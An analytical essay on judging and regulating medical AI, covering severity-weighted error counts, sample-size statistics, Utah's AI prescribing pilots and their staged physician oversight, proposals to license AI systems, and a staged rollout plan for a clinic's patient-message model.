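*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Anderson asked an audience of health executives whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

There can't be one answer for every use, because errors differ so much in the harm they do. Here are two imaginary models, each tested on 1,000 messages:

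| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total if a serious error counts as 4 minor ones | Total if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 1 | 44 | 140 |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 30 | 510 |

Model B makes fewer mistakes, 15 against Model A's 41. It also looks better if a serious error counts as four minor ones, the ratio between the highest and lowest severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues use. Model A is the better choice once a serious error counts as more than seven and a half minor ones. Few doctors would accept a ratio that low if a minor error means giving the wrong closing time and a serious one means telling someone with a stroke to get some sleep. The clinic's doctors should agree on the weights before they see any results, or they may be tempted to choose weights that favour the product they already like.

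Serious errors are rare, so comparing two models by how many they make is unreliable. If the models were equally dangerous, six serious errors would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

Testing the most dangerous kinds of message separately helps. Suppose that 2% of messages are urgent. If the product flags all 600 urgent messages in a test, we can be 95% confident that its chance of missing one is below 0.5%. Missed emergencies would then affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages overall. The clinic would have to search about 30,000 old messages to find 600 urgent ones, but its doctors would have to mark only 600 replies. This method covers only missed emergencies, so wrong doses in ordinary messages need a separate test.

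### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is a good example of a decision based on supervised work instead of an exam. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

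Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | After that | One checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

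By the 3/n rule, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. The result from the first 100 is even weaker evidence about the AI alone, because two doctors approve each prescription before anyone takes it. If a doctor stopped a dangerous prescription the AI had suggested, there would be no adverse event to count. The rejected prescriptions and the reasons for rejecting them are much more informative at that stage.

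The agreement target is also easier to meet than it sounds. An AI whose prescriptions doctors would reject one time in ten has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. A doctor who sees a reasonable prescription on the screen may approve it even if she would have chosen another, so agreement may be higher than if she had examined the patient first. And 95% agreement doesn't show whether the other five prescriptions were slightly too strong or would have harmed someone.

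Suppose that in the third stage the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes a fault in ten of them. The sample has a 90% chance of missing each faulty prescription, so the chance that it misses all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Reviewing every case with a side effect should catch some of the faults that the sample misses, but only after they have affected a patient.

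These risks seem acceptable for acne. A patient whose cream irritates her skin can usually stop using it, and she can message a doctor through the app at no extra cost. The same three stages would be far too lenient for insulin. The pilot's evidence also wouldn't apply to the clinic's messages, even if the same underlying model handled both.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), grants relief from certain rules for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. A vendor in such a scheme might still describe its product as state-approved. The contract also forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output, and it lets state-vetted auditors examine the data. The clinic could ask for the same liability and audit terms in its own contract.

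### An earlier pilot in Utah

Utah had already let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's statement that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure could come from one disagreement in 100 cases, which leaves open a true disagreement rate of up to 4.7%, or from ten in 1,000, which leaves open a rate of up to only 1.7%. A buyer would need to know the number of cases and what the disagreements were about.

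According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. These numbers are larger than Nolla's, which makes sense because a wrong renewal can do more harm than a wrong acne cream.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because the dose may need adjusting or the patient may have started another drug. That is a reasonable description of good practice, though it would be useful to know how often busy doctors make such an assessment when they renew a prescription. The board also complained that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. Tanner reports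 that in November it was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

The incidents so far have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Grading incidents by severity is better than only counting them. But because a practitioner was checking every request, we can't tell from the grades what would have happened without the check.

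### Whether to license AI systems

Some people want to replace temporary pilots with licences. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model law under which a state would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human involved in each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the law's terms. A company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Lawmakers introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

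The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician in its page *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Its October 2026 framework would instead authorise an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", based on evidence, and keep checking its performance. Both sides have interests to protect, since the AMA's members could lose work to AI and the model law would cap some of the damages that patients can claim from companies in the state's trial scheme.

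The AMA's approach fits the evidence on models better. A medical licence covers the whole of medicine because a doctor's training does, and because doctors usually refer patients they can't treat. Success at one task is a much weaker guide to success at another for a model than for a doctor. If Nolla got good results treating acne, a state would have reason to let it continue, but almost no reason to let it assess chest pain.

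The model law sets the right standard for AI, that of a prudent human, because requiring perfection would keep out services that are safer than the care patients now get. But comparing a service with human care takes a large study. If treatment fails for 2% of a doctor's patients, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. A company with a popular service could complete that trial in two years. The 90-day rule is harder to defend, because a slow or understaffed regulator would end up licensing services whose evidence nobody outside the company had examined.

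An exam could still have a place in either scheme. Regulators could write new secret questions for each version of a model, deduct marks for confident errors, and reject products that did badly before they reached patients. They would need to set their own pass mark, since the human one assumes years of training that the model hasn't had. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests adding practical assessments like those that doctors take. Google did something similar with AMIE, a system for taking medical histories. Actors played the patients, and specialists rated the conversations. An examiner could also have an actor pretend to have just received terrible news and check whether the system responded with a joke.

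The same paper expresses the hope that better assessments will eventually let people check only borderline cases, while software accepts the clear successes and rejects the clear failures. That requires good predictions of where a system will fail. The uneven results on discrimination suggest it is too early to depend on a model's own confidence for those predictions.

Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would allow AI to prescribe a drug where state law authorises it. So for now, the rules for an American clinic depend mainly on its state. In November, Utah published a draft law that would sort clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a system that only drafts or suggests could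 operate normally, but one that acts before a clinician has properly reviewed its output would need a special agreement with the state. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving one clinician more replies than she has time to judge wouldn't count as proper review. Under that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot has proper review.

### What the clinic should do

The clinic shouldn't let the model answer patients by itself yet. It should first test the model on old messages and, if that goes well, let it draft replies that a nurse or doctor reads before sending. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The same is true of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time when some of its failures could kill someone.

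A reasonable plan would look like this:

| Stage | Who sees the reply first | What the clinic needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Old messages | A doctor, who marks it | No missed emergencies in 600 urgent messages and no serious errors in 1,000 others |
| Drafts | A nurse or doctor, who can change it | No serious errors in 3,000 drafts as the model wrote them |
| Direct replies on a few simple topics, such as opening hours | The patient | Staff check a weekly sample and every complaint, and add topics one at a time |

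The 3,000 drafts would take the clinic 15 weeks to collect, or less if other clinics shared their results. If none contained a serious error, that would be evidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. Staff would need to keep the model's original drafts, because the replies they finally send show only how well the model and the nurse do together. If a serious error turns up, the clinic should find out why it happened and fix the cause, then start the count again.

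The clinic should also time the nurses, both checking drafts and writing replies from scratch. If checking a draft properly takes three minutes, checking 200 a week takes ten hours. If writing the same replies from scratch takes eleven hours, the product saves only an hour a week, and the nurses will be under pressure to approve drafts without reading them.

Some findings should make the clinic more willing to use the model. Its doctors could mark a set of replies without knowing whether staff or the model had written them. If the staff made clearly more serious errors than the model, requiring the model to make none would mean patients kept getting the worse advice. If patients now wait three weeks for a reply, the clinic could start straight away by using the model to move urgent-looking messages to the top of the queue, as long as staff still read the other messages as soon as they would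 have without it.

The clinic should turn the product down if the vendor won't say which version it is selling, won't give notice of changes, or won't accept any liability for harm. It should also turn it down if the model misses emergencies that a nurse would spot at once, however well it did on the exam. When the vendor replaces the model, the clinic should test the new version on the old messages before it drafts anything for a patient.
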